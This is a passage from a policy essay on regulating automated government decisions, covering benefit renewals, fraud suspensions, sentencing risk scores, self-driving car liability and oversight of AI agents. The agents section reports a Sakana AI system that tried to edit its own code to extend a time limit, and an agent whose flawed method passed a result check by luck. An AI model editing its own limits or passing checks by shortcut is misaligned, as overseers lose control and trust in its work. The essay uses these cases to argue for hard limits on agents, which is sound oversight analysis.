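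Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most developed argument against a general right to have a human decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds that such a right cannot rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on the need for the state to reason about individuals, or on harm to others. In most cases, he would give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would address discrimination, privacy and fair procedure in the machine's design. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but thinks that decisions involving ethical judgment and personal context still need a human.

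But average error rates can mislead. A program may make the same mistake about every hotel cleaner, while clerks' mistakes are scattered. A program can also make many mistakes quickly. If a faulty update wrongly ended 5,000 of the 20,000 renewals in one month, it would offset about 15 months of the program's advantage over the clerks. The comparison with people should include the worst plausible month as well as the average one.

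Dignity can be a reason for or against restricting such a system. Some people find it degrading for a machine to judge them, even correctly. But a claimant who must bring the same documents to an office every year may prefer a program that renews the payment automatically. The objection to machine judgment is stronger when the state accuses or punishes someone, because that person has more reason to want to be heard than someone receiving a routine payment.

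People also need a way to contest mistakes in automated decisions. This is harder when a decision rests on a prediction, because a defendant can't disprove a prediction the way a claimant can disprove a false statement about the present. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, examines eight uses of machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision on the prediction, and argues that the same flaws recur in all of them. For example, an arrest is a poor measure of whether someone committed a crime, the people in the training data may differ from those the program will judge, and many events in people's lives are hard to predict at all. If an agency hires enough staff to hear challenges properly, it may lose the savings that justified the program.

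Even a correct prediction may not justify the decision based on it. A program might correctly identify defendants who will miss a court date, but text reminders or bus fare could get them to court without jailing them. *Against Predictive Optimization* would therefore require developers to justify their tools. The critique is less decisive when the alternative is a human decision-maker, since a judge who sets bail also predicts the future, sometimes badly. It also applies less to a program that checks present facts, such as whether a claimant's income has changed.

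### Moving responsibility instead of banning the system

If a person can't oversee a machine that is otherwise good enough, the law can stop treating them as its overseer. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for authorised self-driving cars. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The company that had the car authorised is responsible instead. The user still has to insure the car and keep it roadworthy.

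The immunity applies only if regulators are satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally, to a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. If the car needs the user to take over, it must give them enough time and cope safely if they don't. These conditions address the handover problem that makes driver supervision unreliable. The immunity would not have protected the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash, because her car was a prototype that no regulator had authorised to drive itself. When the government set out its timetable, it planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

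A benefits agency could follow the same pattern. A regulator would authorise its program for certain decisions, the agency would take full responsibility for them, and caseworkers would handle appeals without answering for errors they had no chance to catch. This would end the pretence that a person reviews each case. But a refund after six months does not undo an eviction, and a public agency pays compensation with taxpayers' money, so the payments may have little effect on its managers. Reassigning responsibility also does not improve a program that is too poor to run alone. It therefore suits systems that have already passed a demanding test.

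### AI agents

Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that someone who gives an AI agent a goal delegates both the task and the judgment about how to do it. They studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked one to compare the speeds of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the figures for each fly and then combined the averages. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass. Someone who checked only the result would have approved the method for the next dataset, where it might fail badly.

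Checking the method takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A Hilltop caseworker has 18 minutes for a whole file. Watching the agents while they work is even harder because their plan keeps changing.

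These observations show how review can fail, but they don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in government offices. Reviewers may also lack the time to check every action. If an agent takes 20 actions on each of 10,000 files, a reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each action needs 833 hours. The agency's four reviewers have 600 hours between them, and 15 seconds is too short to understand anything complicated.

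It makes more sense to limit what an agent can do. The agency could let it read files and draft letters freely, but require a person's approval before it stops a payment or contacts an employer. If the agent proposed 1,000 such actions a month, reviewers could spend half an hour on each and have 100 hours left for sampling the rest of its work. The agent must not be able to change these limits. Passi and Singh describe a system built by the company Sakana AI that, when its experiments ran over a time limit, tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A payment system that rejects the agent's commands is therefore a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to stop payments.

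Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clear division of roles between the people responsible. They add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A regulator who restricts agents by the actions they can take, such as ending a benefit, would not have to predict every use.

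### One procedure, three cases

A regulator can combine these considerations into four questions, asked in order:

1. Would the use be wrong even if the algorithm were always right? If so, prohibit it.
2. Does the decision need individual discretion? If so, a person must make it, and the algorithm may inform them only if tests show that it helps.
3. Can outsiders verify that the algorithm is good enough for the stakes, compared with the existing process? If not, keep it out of use until they can.
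4. Does safety depend on an overseer? If so, the overseers must pass a test in their own office. If they fail, narrow the use, slow it down, add an independent check or withdraw it.

| | Routine benefit renewal | Suspension for suspected fraud | Criminal sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong however accurate? | No | No | Disputed |
| Need for discretion | Little | Some, over hardship and doubtful evidence | Great |
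| Can outsiders verify it? | Yes, against records | Yes, by investigating a sample | Only partly, and years later |
| Does safety depend on an overseer? | Not for renewals | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Automate renewals, but not refusals | Let a flag open an inquiry, but not stop a payment | Keep the score out of the sentence |

For routine renewals, the agency could let its program extend any claim whose income and housing records have not changed and send the others to a caseworker. If the program renews 17,000 of the 20,000 claims, reviewing the other 3,000 for 12 minutes each takes 600 hours, instead of the 4,000 hours needed to review them all. Because the program can't end a payment, even a disastrous update would lead the agency to overpay rather than cause anyone to lose their home. The agency should still reopen a random sample of renewals to look for overpayments, and publish the criteria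 so that claimants and courts can check them.

Suspensions for suspected fraud need tighter limits. If a wrongful stop does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, even Riverside's careful review does more harm than paying everyone, by 520 units to 400. Suppose Riverside told claimants the reason for each flag and waited two weeks for an answer, and that this halved the 120 wrongful stops. If an undetected fraudulent claim would run for six months, the wait would add about 30 units of harm across the 360 fraudulent claims that Riverside stops. The total harm would be about 310 units, with 240 from wrongful stops, 40 from missed fraud and 30 from the delay. That is less than the harm from paying everyone, so Riverside could use the program if a trial confirmed those figures. Hilltop should not suspend payments on the program's flags until its caseworkers have the time and authority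 to investigate them and have passed a test.

Some people object to risk scores in sentencing because they believe it is always wrong to punish someone for a crime they have not yet committed. Others reply that judges have long considered how dangerous an offender is, and that a tested score would at least be more consistent than a hunch. A regulator does not have to settle this dispute, because the answers to the later questions support restriction either way. A judge has to balance blame, mercy and deterrence as well as risk, and has no good way to tell whether a score is wrong about the person in court. Research on Virginia's courts found no robust evidence that risk scores reduced reoffending. Until someone shows that judges sentence better with a score than without one, courts should not use scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Probation services could still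 test whether scores help them decide whom to offer drug treatment or housing first, since a mistake there would delay someone's place on a programme rather than put them in prison for months.
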